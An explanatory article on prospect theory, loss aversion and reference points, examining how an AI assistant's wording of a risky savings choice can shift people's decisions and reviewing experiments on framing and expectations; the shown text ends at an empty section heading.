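# How AI Assistants Set Reference Points and Frames for Risky Choices

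## Reference points, frames and why an assistant has to choose among them

People mostly judge a risky choice by what they would gain or lose relative to a level they treat as normal, called their reference point. For someone deciding what to do with savings, the reference point is often the current balance, but it can also be a sum they expected or hoped for, and the wording of the options can change it. A frame is one of several accurate descriptions of the same options and outcomes. A gain frame states what people keep or win, and a loss frame states what they lose or miss. Psychologists have shown since the late 1970s that changing the frame can change what people choose, even when the options stay the same.

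When an AI assistant explains a risky choice, most natural wordings include a reference point for counting gains and losses. The assistant therefore influences which preference the person expresses, whether or not anyone designed it to.

### The value function

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed what is now the standard account of how people actually make risky choices. In the older model, expected utility theory, people weigh the utility of each final state by its probability, so how they reach a given level of wealth makes no difference. Kahneman and Tversky found that it does make a difference. They told 70 people to imagine they had received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, then offered them a choice between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000, and 84% took the sure 500. They told 68 others to imagine they had received 2,000, then had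 them choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Both groups faced the same final sums, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. People had evidently ignored the bonus, which was common to both options, and judged the rest as a gain or a loss.

Prospect theory accordingly attaches value to the change from the reference point, x, and gives the reference point itself a value of zero. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, write the value function in a common form:

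- v(x) = x^ρ for a gain (x ≥ 0)
- v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ for a loss (x < 0)

When the exponent ρ is below 1, each further dollar gained or lost counts for less than the one before. The difference between gaining 100 and gaining 200 seems larger than the difference between gaining 1,100 and gaining 1,200. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, call this diminishing sensitivity. It makes people cautious about gains, because the second half of a big win adds less than the first half, and it makes them take risks over losses, because the second half of a big loss hurts less than the first half.

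The other parameter, λ, is the ratio of the weight on a loss to the weight on an equal gain. Loss aversion means that λ is above 1. It puts a kink in the curve at the reference point, and it explains why people turn down fair bets: most of the undergraduates whom Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, asked would not stake $10 on a coin toss unless they stood to win at least $30. (Prospect theory has a further part, which replaces probabilities with decision weights that exaggerate small chances and shrink moderate and large ones.)

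In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, from 150 articles. They found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. That is good reason to use 2 as a round figure, but the value isn't settled. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this result with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25 and with two smaller meta-analyses, which found 1.31 for gambles with gains and losses and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, for consumers' brand choices.

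People also vary widely around the average. Chapman and colleagues ran three surveys of representative American samples, with real payoffs, and estimated that around half of the population is loss tolerant, with λ below 1. In one survey, 60% of respondents accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, though they could have declined and lost nothing, compared with only 28% of a student sample. Since most earlier estimates come from students and laboratories, λ = 2 probably describes students and lab participants better than the general public who would use an assistant.

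### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration of framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read a gain frame:

- Program A saves 200 people (72% chose it).
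- Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody (28%).

Another group, of 155, read a loss frame:

- Under Program C, 400 people die (22%).
- Under Program D there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 die (78%).

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. The framing gap, the share choosing the safe option under the gain frame minus the share choosing it under the loss frame, was 50 percentage points. Kahneman and Tversky attribute the gap to the versions' different reference points. When outcomes are described as people "saved", the reference point is a state in which the disease has killed all 600, so every outcome is a gain or no change. When they are described as people who "die", the reference point is a state in which nobody has died, so every outcome is a loss or no change.

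This result comes mainly from diminishing sensitivity, with some help from the decision weights. People often attribute it to loss aversion, a mistake that leads to wrong predictions elsewhere. With ρ at 0.5, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and the probabilities unweighted, saving 200 people for certain is worth √200, or about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the safe programme wins. In the loss frame, 400 certain deaths are worth −20λ and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.3λ, so the gamble wins. λ multiplies both sides of that comparison, so it cannot change which is larger. If ρ were 1, the options would tie in both frames, whatever the value of λ. The decision weights contribute because people underweight a moderate or high probability relative to a certainty, which makes a possible gain somewhat less attractive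 and a possible loss somewhat less unpleasant. All the outcomes in each version lie on one side of the reference point, and loss aversion starts to matter when a single gamble can end on either side.

Diminishing sensitivity may not be the whole explanation either. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and "400 people will die" doesn't mention the other 200, whereas the risky programmes state both possible outcomes. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, which covers 81 variants of such problems, notes that the usual pattern can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the descriptions give the positive half, the negative half or both. This is rather encouraging for designers of assistants, who can control the completeness of a description more easily than the curvature of a user's value function.

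### Three kinds of framing

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which the wording affects how willing people are to take a risk. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) distinguished it from two other kinds of framing in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*. They argued that results seemed to conflict because researchers had been using the same word for different processes.

Attribute framing concerns a single feature of a single thing, with no gamble involved. *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences Of Framing* (2011) recounts an experiment in which people valued ground beef labeled "80% lean" at 8 cents a pound more than ground beef labeled "20% fat". An assistant also frames an attribute when it says that a fund beat its benchmark in seven years out of ten, or that it failed to in three.

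Goal framing concerns how persuasive a message is. The message encourages an act by describing either the benefit of doing it or the loss from not doing it, for example "if you start contributing now you will get your employer's match" or "if you don't start now you will miss your employer's match". Both wordings encourage people to contribute, whereas in risky-choice framing the two wordings tend to favour different options.

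An assistant's answer to one question about money can easily contain all three kinds of framing. The distinction matters when someone tests that answer, because a remedy for one kind may not work for another. Risky-choice framing most directly affects which option a person picks, and it is also the kind for which the arithmetic of reference points gives definite results.

### A savings decision

A person who has $50,000 must choose between ending up with $52,000 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $60,000 or $46,000. The gamble averages $53,000, which is $1,000 more than the safe option. To isolate the effect of loss aversion, assume that the value function is linear on each side of the reference point (ρ = 1), that λ = 2, and that the person weights outcomes by their stated probabilities.

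From a reference point of $50,000, the safe option is a gain of $2,000, and the gamble is an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $4,000. Because the loss counts double, the gamble is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $8,000, or $1,000, so the safe option has the higher value. The same calculation gives different results from other reference points, and the last column of the table has a sentence an assistant might use in each case.

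| Reference point | Value of safe option | Value of gamble | Preferred | A sentence that would suggest this reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 6 | 7 | Gamble | "You will have at least $46,000 either way; the safe option adds $6,000 to that, and the gamble adds $14,000 or nothing, at even odds." |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | Safe | "You have $50,000 now; the safe option adds $2,000, and the gamble adds $10,000 or costs you $4,000, at even odds." |
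| 56 | −8 | −8 | Neither | "You said you were aiming for $56,000; the safe option leaves you $4,000 short, and the gamble puts you $4,000 over or $10,000 short, at even odds." |
| 60 | −16 | −14 | Gamble | "The most you can end up with is $60,000; the safe option falls $8,000 short of that, and the gamble gets you there or falls $14,000 short, at even odds." |

Three of these sentences are true of anyone in this position. The one about $56,000 is true only if the person has mentioned such a target, as people often do when they talk to an assistant about their savings.

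The safe option wins only for reference points between $48,000 and $56,000. At a reference point of $46,000 or below, neither of the gamble's outcomes counts as a loss, and at $60,000 or above, neither counts as a gain. In both ranges, loss aversion doesn't change which option ranks higher, so the gamble wins because its average is higher. Between $46,000 and $60,000, one of the gamble's outcomes is a gain and the other is a loss that counts double, which makes the gamble less attractive. This effect is strongest at a reference point of $52,000, where the safe option is worth 0 and the gamble is worth −2.

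So the rule of thumb that gain frames make people cautious and loss frames make them bold does not carry over to this table, where the frame that favours caution mixes gains and losses. The table's results also depend on its linear value function and its value of λ. With ρ below about 0.82, the person would prefer the safe option from $46,000 as well, as in the disease problem. Any ρ below 1 also breaks the tie at $56,000 in the gamble's favour. If λ is below 1.5, the person would prefer the gamble even from the current balance of $50,000, and if λ is below about 1.33, they would prefer it from every reference point. The predicted choice would therefore be the same under all four sentences for someone with the lowest of the published averages, 1.31, or for any of the loss-tolerant people in Chapman and colleagues' surveys.

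*Prospect Theory* assumes that people left to themselves usually take their current assets as the reference point, but it allows for exceptions. For example, people experience an unexpected tax deduction from a pay cheque as a loss rather than a smaller gain, because they were counting on the full amount. Tversky and Kahneman add that social norms and aspirations, realistic or not, can also serve as reference points, and researchers still disagree about which of these applies when. Labels can also determine the reference point. When a proposal came up to let shops charge card users more than cash customers, the credit-card industry's representatives asked for the difference to be called a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. The prices were the same under either name, but "surcharge" makes the lower price the normal one, and customers mind paying extra more than they mind forgoing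 a discount.

If an assistant tries to avoid choosing a reference point by giving only the totals ($52,000 for certain, or an even chance of $60,000 or $46,000), the reader will still supply one, perhaps most likely from something the assistant said earlier. Business schools have long told students to think in terms of total assets, but Kahneman and Tversky thought this advice was easier to give than to follow, since people find it more natural to see financial outcomes as gains and losses.

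### Why an assistant is not a printed form

Printed forms also frame choices. A pension provider's leaflet has to describe the options in some order and wording, which may sway readers. But the text is written once and is the same for every reader, so a regulator or critic can examine and challenge it. If the wording turns out to favour one option, the provider can change it.

An assistant writes a new description each time, so no one can approve the text in advance. If two people have the same $50,000 and the same two options, one can get the sentence about $46,000 and the other the sentence about $60,000. One person who asks twice can get both. A reviewer who checks ten answers learns little about the next one, so the reviewer has to find out how often each frame appears and for whom.

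The assistant also adapts its description to the user. If someone writes "I was really hoping to get to 60", it is likely to measure both options against $60,000. If they write "I just don't want to end up with nothing", it is likely to start from the guaranteed $46,000. Both replies would be accurate, and most people would call them attentive. But on the figures in the table, someone who prefers the safe option when outcomes are measured from today's balance would switch to the gamble after either reply. A general instruction to sound encouraging, or to keep users focused on their goals, could have the same effect without mentioning risk.

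An assistant's wording also matters because it can reach many people. A financial adviser who habitually talks about shortfalls affects a few hundred clients, and other advisers have other habits, but one assistant may describe such choices to millions. If its usual wording changed the decisions of only 2 in every 100 people, 20,000 out of a million would choose differently without having seen the other description.

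## Measuring how far wording moves people's choices

To find out how much a frame matters, researchers give two groups of people the same choice, worded differently for each group, and compare what they choose. The difference between the groups' choices, or framing gap, is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because the wordings often differ in more than the frame and the groups are often too small to give a precise answer.

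### Estimating a framing gap

Suppose two groups face the savings case, one reading the sentence that starts from the guaranteed $46,000 and the other reading the one that starts from the $60,000 maximum. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second choose the safe option, the framing gap is 15 percentage points. A linear value function favours the gamble in both frames, so a gap of this size would suggest that people have diminishing sensitivity.

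Researchers have to assign the wording each user reads at random. If the assistant chooses the wording to suit the user, the groups differ before they read anything, since someone who writes that they were hoping for $60,000 may already have been keener on the gamble. Randomizing by person is also better than randomizing by conversation, because someone who asks twice could otherwise end up in both groups.

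Both wordings must contain the same facts, as the two sentences about the savings case do. Everything else should stay the same, including the order of the options, the length, the tone and any recommendation. This is easy on a printed form, but an assistant told to change the frame may change several of these at once. The researcher therefore has to either fix the text in advance or read the transcripts afterwards to see what people saw.

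The size of each group depends on the gap that the researcher wants to be able to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected to choose the safe option in the two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For 60% against 45%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 people per group. Around an even split, a gap of 5 points needs about 1,560 people per group, and a gap of 2 points needs about 9,800.

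Even a study with the right number of people leaves much uncertainty. If a study with 170 people per group finds a gap of exactly 15 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 26 points. The researcher can be fairly confident that the wording matters, but can't tell whether its effect is small or large.

### Framing effects in larger samples

The 50-point gap in the disease problem is a poor guide to what a designer should expect. In a 1998 meta-analysis of risky-choice experiments, Anton Kühberger found a small to moderate average effect, with large differences between research designs. In 2018, Steiger and Kühberger reanalysed the same experiments with a method that accounts for publication bias and estimated a larger average effect. Because the effect varies so much with the design, an experiment with conditions similar to the assistant's is more useful than either average.

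The effect extends well beyond students. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a framing problem from Tversky and Kahneman to 2,058 Americans recruited to be representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Each person read either the gain frame or the loss frame and rated their preference between the two programmes on a six-point scale. People who read the loss frame leaned more towards the risky programme. About three weeks later the researchers asked the same people again, and the difference between the groups reappeared.

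Everyone saw the same frame both times, and some will have remembered their earlier answer. The repeat therefore shows that the difference between the groups is stable, but not how many individuals would change their minds under the other frame. The rating scale can detect small shifts in preference, but a researcher can't work out from a shift in the average rating how many people would choose differently. To estimate a framing gap, the researcher has to ask for a choice, or at least count how many people fall on each side of the scale's midpoint.

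### The dispute over loss aversion

Loss aversion does not affect a comparison between the $46,000 and $60,000 sentences, but it matters when an assistant measures from the current balance of $50,000. Researchers disagree about how strong loss aversion is, and some doubt that it is a general tendency.

In 2018 David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that the evidence does not show that losses generally have more impact than gains. They suggested that inertia may explain why people tend to keep what they already have, a tendency others cite as a sign of loss aversion. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 with data from several large samples. They found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience, though it was weaker in people who knew more about the subject of the choice.

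The average λ in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis supports the defenders, while the many loss-tolerant people in Chapman and colleagues' surveys give the critics some support. The survey by Toubia and colleagues contains evidence for both. As loss aversion predicts, people wanted more money to accept a change than others would pay for one. But contrary to loss aversion, they rated a gamble as more attractive when it included a possible loss. The average loss-aversion coefficient in that survey was 0.96. If it means the same as λ, the average respondent was not loss averse, but the comparison is loose because the estimate comes from a different kind of task.

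The cause matters to a designer because the two explanations call for different remedies. If people keep an option because giving it up feels like a loss, describing the outcomes differently could change their choice, but if they keep it because switching takes effort, the wording will probably matter less than the number of steps. Reasonable estimates of λ lie on both sides of 1.5, the value at which the predicted choice from $50,000 changes, so a designer who needs to know which option a frame favours will have to measure its effect on people's choices.

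### A chatbot that names the status quo

An assistant can set a reference point simply by telling people which option they already have. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested this on 1,100 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, who chatted with a scripted bot built on GPT-4o mini. The bot began with some unrelated questions and then posed one of three hypothetical choices, which the researchers adapted from experiments that Samuelson and Zeckhauser published in 1988:

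- **Budget:** a safety commission can give 60% of its money to car safety and 40% to highway safety, or divide it equally.
- **Investment:** someone with an inheritance can invest in a moderate-risk company, whose stock gains 9% on average, or a high-risk one, whose stock gains 28% on average.
- **Jobs:** an academic can work at a prestigious college with a fair chance of tenure (College A) or at a less prestigious one with a good chance (College B).

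In the neutral version, neither option was the current one. In the other two versions, the bot described one option as the status quo, for example by offering the choice to "remain at College A" or move to College B. The table gives the shares Pilli and Nallur report for people who had answered only easy questions beforehand.

| Option | Chose it when it was the status quo | Chose it when neither was | Chose it when the other was | Reported effect (h) |
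|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget: 60% to car safety | 51% | 23% | 14% | 0.79 |
| Investment: moderate-risk company | 74% | 73% | 22% | 0.09 |
| Jobs: College A | 70% | 55% | 53% | 0.47 |

The last column is Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Pilli and Nallur conclude that naming the status quo had a large effect on the budget, a medium effect on the choice of job and no effect on the investment.

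The reported h of 0.09 for the investment result is inconsistent with a fall from 74% to 22%, which gives an h of about 1.09 and would be the largest of the three effects. The 0.09 matches the difference between the two groups' rates of keeping the investment they started with, which were 74% for the moderate-risk investment and 78% for the high-risk one. The other reported values of h also match this type of comparison. It shows whether people keep one option more often than the other, so it can be near zero even when the status quo strongly affects both groups.

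Alternatively, the table may have the high-risk group's choices reversed. If so, 78% of that group chose the moderate-risk company, close to the 73% in the neutral group, and there was no effect. A reanalysis of the public data could settle the question. Until then, the investment scenario is not good evidence that people resist this kind of influence or that they are especially open to it.

The budget result is more secure because the reported shares differ by 37 points. For the jobs, the shares differ by 17 points, and with groups of 70 and 51 people, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about zero to 34 points.

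The bot also changed more than one thing at a time. It always listed the status quo first, so the order of the options may account for part of the effect. Telling people that they already work at College A also changes the facts. People with a job usually have colleagues and a home nearby, and moving costs money, so preferring to stay may be sensible. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when a chatbot tells them what they have, which includes more than their response to a frame.

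### Gain and loss wording in a chat

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested the wording more directly, in a separate study of 548 people. (The paper also covers the status quo, but with the same 1,100 people, so it does not replicate those results.) Each participant faced one of three problems:

- **Tunnel:** a transport officer must choose between two plans for 100 people stranded after an accident. One plan saves 25 of them, or lets 75 die, and the other has a one-quarter chance of saving everyone.
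- **Restaurant:** a closer restaurant has a rating of 6 out of 10 and a more distant one has 7. The bot gave the distances either in miles or in minutes by bus.
- **Transport:** the choice is between a car and public transport for a 10-mile trip, with or without a note about carbon emissions.

Half the participants first answered easy yes-or-no questions. The other half had to compare several items described in terms of one another and memorise the details of the last one. The table gives the reported effects in approximate percentage points, assuming choices were close to an even split.

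| Problem | Effect after easy questions | Effect after hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | h = 0.21 (about 10 points) | h = 0.73 (about 36 points) |
| Restaurant | h = 0.29 (about 14 points) | h = 0.14 (about 7 points) |
| Transport | h = 0.23 (about 11 points) | h = 0.57 (about 28 points) |

Only the tunnel and transport effects after hard questions were statistically significant. But with about 45 people per group, the study could reliably detect only gaps of around 30 points or more, so the other effects could still be large enough to matter to a designer.

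Pilli and Nallur also conclude that a demanding conversation makes people more susceptible to framing, which would matter a great deal for assistants because people often ask about money after a long and complicated exchange. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The status-quo paper reports a 95% interval of 0.43 to 1.15 for the budget effect, which fits the size of its groups. The framing paper reports almost the same estimate from the same data, but with an interval half as wide, 0.60 to 0.96. The intervals for its framing results are also too narrow. With intervals of the right width, the difference between easy and hard questions has a p-value of about 0.08 for the tunnel problem and 0.26 for the transport problem, so neither is significant at the usual 5% level.

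The tunnel problem gives the best evidence on whether gain and loss wording affects choices in a chat. Its two results average to an effect of about 23 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 37. Its description of the safe plan is incomplete in the same way as the disease problem's, which may account for some of the effect.

In the transport problem, only one group received a note on how much carbon dioxide a person saves by giving up a 20-mile car commute, so the problem doesn't really test framing. The figures were also wrong. The note gave the saving as 9 kg a day, or more than 21,700 kg a year, but 9 kg a day is less than 3,300 kg a year.

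### Advice and real money

All the choices in these chatbot studies were hypothetical, but Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a real prize in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the money they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, participants discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, or received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

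Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it wrote about eight times as many words. But they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less with the AI to £1 more, so the AI could still have reduced donations by as much as a third.

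The experiment tested the effect of advice rather than framing. The researchers did not vary whether the AI described the money as something to keep or lose, and participants did not choose between a safe option and a risky one. The AI also had little reason to push people in any particular direction. The amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model adapts to the person it is talking to. Researchers should therefore measure an assistant's frames in real conversations, because its answers to isolated test questions may be quite different.

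None of these studies randomizes whether an assistant that writes its own answers describes a decision with real stakes in terms of gains or losses. A brief search found no other study that does, though a more thorough search might.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could scale the savings case down to $52 for certain or an even chance of $60 or $46, and pay out the result. They would randomly assign each participant an assistant instructed to measure the options from either the lowest outcome or the highest, then let people talk to it freely. The analysis should keep every participant in their assigned group, even if the assistant ignored its instruction, because dropping those conversations would undo the randomization. These lapses make the gap harder to detect. If the assistant followed the instruction in four out of five conversations and used similar wording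 for both groups in the rest, the researchers would measure a true gap of 15 points as 12, and would need about 270 people per group instead of 170.

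## Working out which reference point a person already uses

Most people who ask an assistant about a risky choice already have a reference point. Researchers have proposed several sources for it, and their experiments have given conflicting results about which is most common. An assistant can learn more by asking, but a careless question can replace the person's reference point with a new one.

### Six candidates in the savings case

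Economists usually take the reference point to be the status quo, as Kahneman and Tversky did for most choices. This assumption fits Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, in which people tended to keep whichever option they already had. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed instead that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) argued that goals can also be reference points, so someone who just misses a target feels a loss even if they are better off than before.

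Another candidate is the best outcome a person can be sure of getting. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, call this rule MaxMin because it takes the worst outcome of each option and picks the highest of these. In the savings case, the worst outcomes are $52,000 and $46,000, so the reference point is $52,000.

People may also measure from a past value, such as the highest balance an account ever reached or the price they paid for an investment. Small investors and homeowners are reluctant to sell for less than they paid, which economists call the disposition effect. People get used to a new level gradually, and Hal Arkes and colleagues found in 2008 that they adapt more after a gain than after a loss of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman mentioned that people may also compare themselves with others.

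The table gives an example of each, in thousands of dollars, with the linear value function and λ = 2 as before.

| Source | Example | Value of safe option | Value of gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | The balance is $50,000 | 2 | 1 | Safe |
| Recent expectations | The person was counting on $60,000 | −16 | −14 | Gamble |
| Goal | A deposit on a flat costs $58,000 | −12 | −11 | Gamble |
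| Best guaranteed outcome | The safe option pays $52,000 | 0 | −2 | Safe |
| Past peak | The balance was once $62,000, and $57,000 now seems normal | −10 | −9.5 | Gamble |
| What others have | A sister has $54,000 | −4 | −5 | Safe |

The amount a person uses as a reference point matters more than where it comes from. A goal of $55,000 would favour the safe option, while comparison with a sister who has $60,000 would favour the gamble. For the person who compares against a past peak, time alone could change the prediction, because the safe option has the higher value once $55,000 seems normal.

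### Expectations as the reference point

Kőszegi and Rabin's model is the most fully worked out of these theories. It adds two kinds of utility together:

- u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is the outcome and r is the reference point. Consumption utility, m(c), is what the outcome is worth in itself. Gain-loss utility, μ, depends on the difference between m(c) and m(r), and it has the same kink and diminishing sensitivity as prospect theory's value function. For modest sums of money, m(c) is roughly the sum itself. In the simplest version, each dollar of gain adds η to utility and each dollar of loss subtracts ηλ, so η is the weight on gains and losses relative to consumption.

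The λ in this model differs from the λ in prospect theory. With η = 1 and λ = 2, a dollar that adds to a gain is worth 2 and a dollar that reduces a loss is worth 3. The person therefore chooses as if they had a prospect-theory λ of 1.5. In the savings case, this makes the two options equally attractive from a reference point of $50,000.

People are often unsure what to expect, so in the model r can be a set of possible outcomes with probabilities. Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50 compares it with both. The $50 counts as a $50 gain and a $50 loss, each weighted by one half, so with λ = 2 and η = 1 the gain-loss utility is −25.

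A person's reference point comes from the expectations they held between first thinking about the decision and shortly before the outcome. People may update their beliefs immediately, but their reference point takes longer to change. If someone learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected $100 is not coming, they will still feel its absence as a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that deciding which expectations are recent enough takes judgement.

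Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* uses an insurance example to show how much expectations can matter. A person can pay $55 to avoid a 50% chance of having to pay $100. If they expected to pay nothing, both options are losses, and diminishing sensitivity leads them to take the risk. If they had already budgeted $55 for insurance, paying it is neither a gain nor a loss, while going without means an even chance of being $45 worse off or $55 better off than expected. If losses count twice as much as gains, they buy the insurance.

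Expectations also depend on what people plan to do, so the theory needs a rule for which plans they can hold. Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan a personal equilibrium if the person would want to carry it out once they expected to. In symbols, where U(G | F) is the expected utility of choosing G after expecting F:

- F is a personal equilibrium if U(F | F) ≥ U(G | F) for every available option G.

More than one plan can pass this test. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people then choose the one with the highest expected utility, called the preferred personal equilibrium. The condition changes when someone commits to an option long before learning the outcome, because the reference point has time to adjust to that choice. In the savings case, a person committing this early would choose the safe option, which is worth 52. The gamble is worth 49.5, which is its average of 53 minus 3.5 for the possible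 disappointment.

The theory can also explain much of the evidence that people use the status quo as their reference point, since people in those experiments probably expected to keep what they had. When a chatbot tells someone that they already work at College A, it gives them both a status quo and a reason to expect to stay. The two theories' predictions differ when people expect change. A shopkeeper does not feel selling stock as a loss, and an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 is disappointed with $50,000 even though it adds to their wealth.

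### A comparison of reference-point rules

Baillon and colleagues tested six reference point rules on 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova. Each person made 70 choices between two gambles or between a gamble and a guaranteed sum, and had a one-in-three chance of playing one of those choices for real. Those who played won an average of 330 lei, more than half the average weekly wage.

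The researchers selected the choices so that the rules would imply widely different reference points. They then fitted the same model of utility curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion under every rule, and estimated how likely each person was to be using each rule.

| Rule | Reference point | In the savings case | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status Quo | What the person already has | $50,000 | 30% |
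| MaxMin | The highest of the options' worst outcomes | $52,000 | 30% |
| Prospect Itself | All of an option's possible outcomes, with their probabilities | $52,000 for the safe option; $46,000 or $60,000 for the gamble | 20% |
| MinMax | The lowest of the options' best outcomes | $52,000 | 10% |
| Expected Value | Each option's own average | $52,000 for the safe option; $53,000 for the gamble | 6% |
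| X at Max P | The most likely single outcome | $52,000 | 1% |

Baillon and colleagues conclude that the status quo and MaxMin are the most common reference points and that at most 20% of people use expectations, although the shares for Prospect Itself and Expected Value add up to about 26%. The status quo and MaxMin remained the most common when the researchers changed the model's assumptions. When they removed probability weighting from the expectation-based rules alone, Prospect Itself's share fell to 10% and MaxMin's rose to 44%.

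The six rules predicted about 70% of the choices left out of the estimation. No rule could do much better, because people who faced the same choice twice gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

Knowing a person's reference point is not enough to predict their choice, because people who used different rules also differed in loss aversion. The median λ was 2.24 for those who used MaxMin and 0.50 for those who used MinMax. In the savings case, both groups would measure gains and losses from $52,000, but with a linear value function the MaxMin group would take the safe option and the MinMax group would gamble.

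This is the best direct comparison of the rules, but it counts less against Kőszegi and Rabin's theory than it appears to. Participants first saw each pair of gambles when they had to choose, so they had little time to form expectations about it. For such surprise decisions, the theory sets the reference point at what the person expected beforehand. Participants may have expected only the participation fee, which the researchers counted as the status quo. The Prospect Itself rule comes from the version of the theory for commitments made long before the outcome.

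The experiment also provides little evidence about how status-quo users respond to losses. All the payoffs were positive and came on top of the fee, so none was a loss from their reference point, whereas the savings gamble could cost them $4,000. Baillon and colleagues did not test goals or past choices as reference points either, because their rules used only the payoffs and probabilities of the options on offer.

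### Experiments that change what people expect

A more direct test of the expectations theory changes what people expect while keeping what they have the same. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, did this with students in Bonn, who counted the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones. They earned 20 cents per correct table and could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Before starting, each student chose one of two sealed envelopes, which they opened only after they had stopped working. One contained a card entitling the student to their earnings, and the other a card entitling them to a fixed sum instead. The fixed sum was €3 for one group of 60 students and €7 for another.

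If the status quo is the reference point, the fixed sum should not affect how long people work, because effort cannot change it. If expectations are the reference point, people should want their earnings to be close to the fixed sum, so that neither card disappoints them. With η = 1 and λ = 2, an extra euro of earnings is worth 75 cents to someone below the fixed sum: 50 cents for the even chance of receiving it and 25 cents because it reduces the possible disappointment. Above the fixed sum, an extra euro increases the possible disappointment and is worth only 25 cents. Many people should therefore stop working exactly when their earnings reach the fixed sum.

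The students behaved as the expectations theory predicts. Those with the €7 card worked significantly longer, and many in each group stopped exactly at their own fixed sum, while few stopped at the other group's. Students who were more loss averse in a separate set of lotteries also stopped closer to the fixed sum. Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments to rule out other explanations, such as that students stopped at the fixed sum merely because the number was prominent, or that they worked harder to repay a generous experimenter. But later experiments with the same counting task have not given clean and robust support for the theory.

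Experiments on ownership conflict more sharply. Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave people an item and varied their chance of being allowed to exchange it. Those with a lower chance were more likely to keep the item when they had the choice. In a second experiment, people with a high probability of getting an item asked 20–30% more to give it up than those with a low probability. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, treated a mug and a pen identically except for the probability that people would own each one. They found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce people's usual tendency to keep what they have.

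One explanation is that expectations affect different people in opposite ways. Kőszegi and Rabin's example of a shoe shopper shows how. Suppose the shoes are worth v to her and she had expected to get them free with probability q and otherwise not at all. If she unexpectedly has to pay, the highest price she will accept is:

- v × [1 − (1 − q) × η(λ − 1) ÷ (1 + ηλ)]

With v = $100, η = 1 and λ = 2, the price rises from $70 when q is 10% to about $97 when q is 90%, because going without the shoes hurts more when she expected to own them. If λ is 0.5, the term λ − 1 is negative and the effect reverses, so the price falls from $130 to about $103.

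Lorenz Goette, Charles Sprenger and colleagues tested this in later experiments by measuring people's attitudes to gains and losses before changing their expectations. Loss-averse people responded as the theory predicts, and loss-tolerant people tended to respond in the opposite direction. If about half the public is loss tolerant, as Chapman and colleagues estimate, the average response could be close to zero even when most individuals respond strongly. An assistant can therefore learn something from a statement such as "I was expecting 60", but the statement doesn't imply the same thing for every user.

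### Evidence from races and game shows

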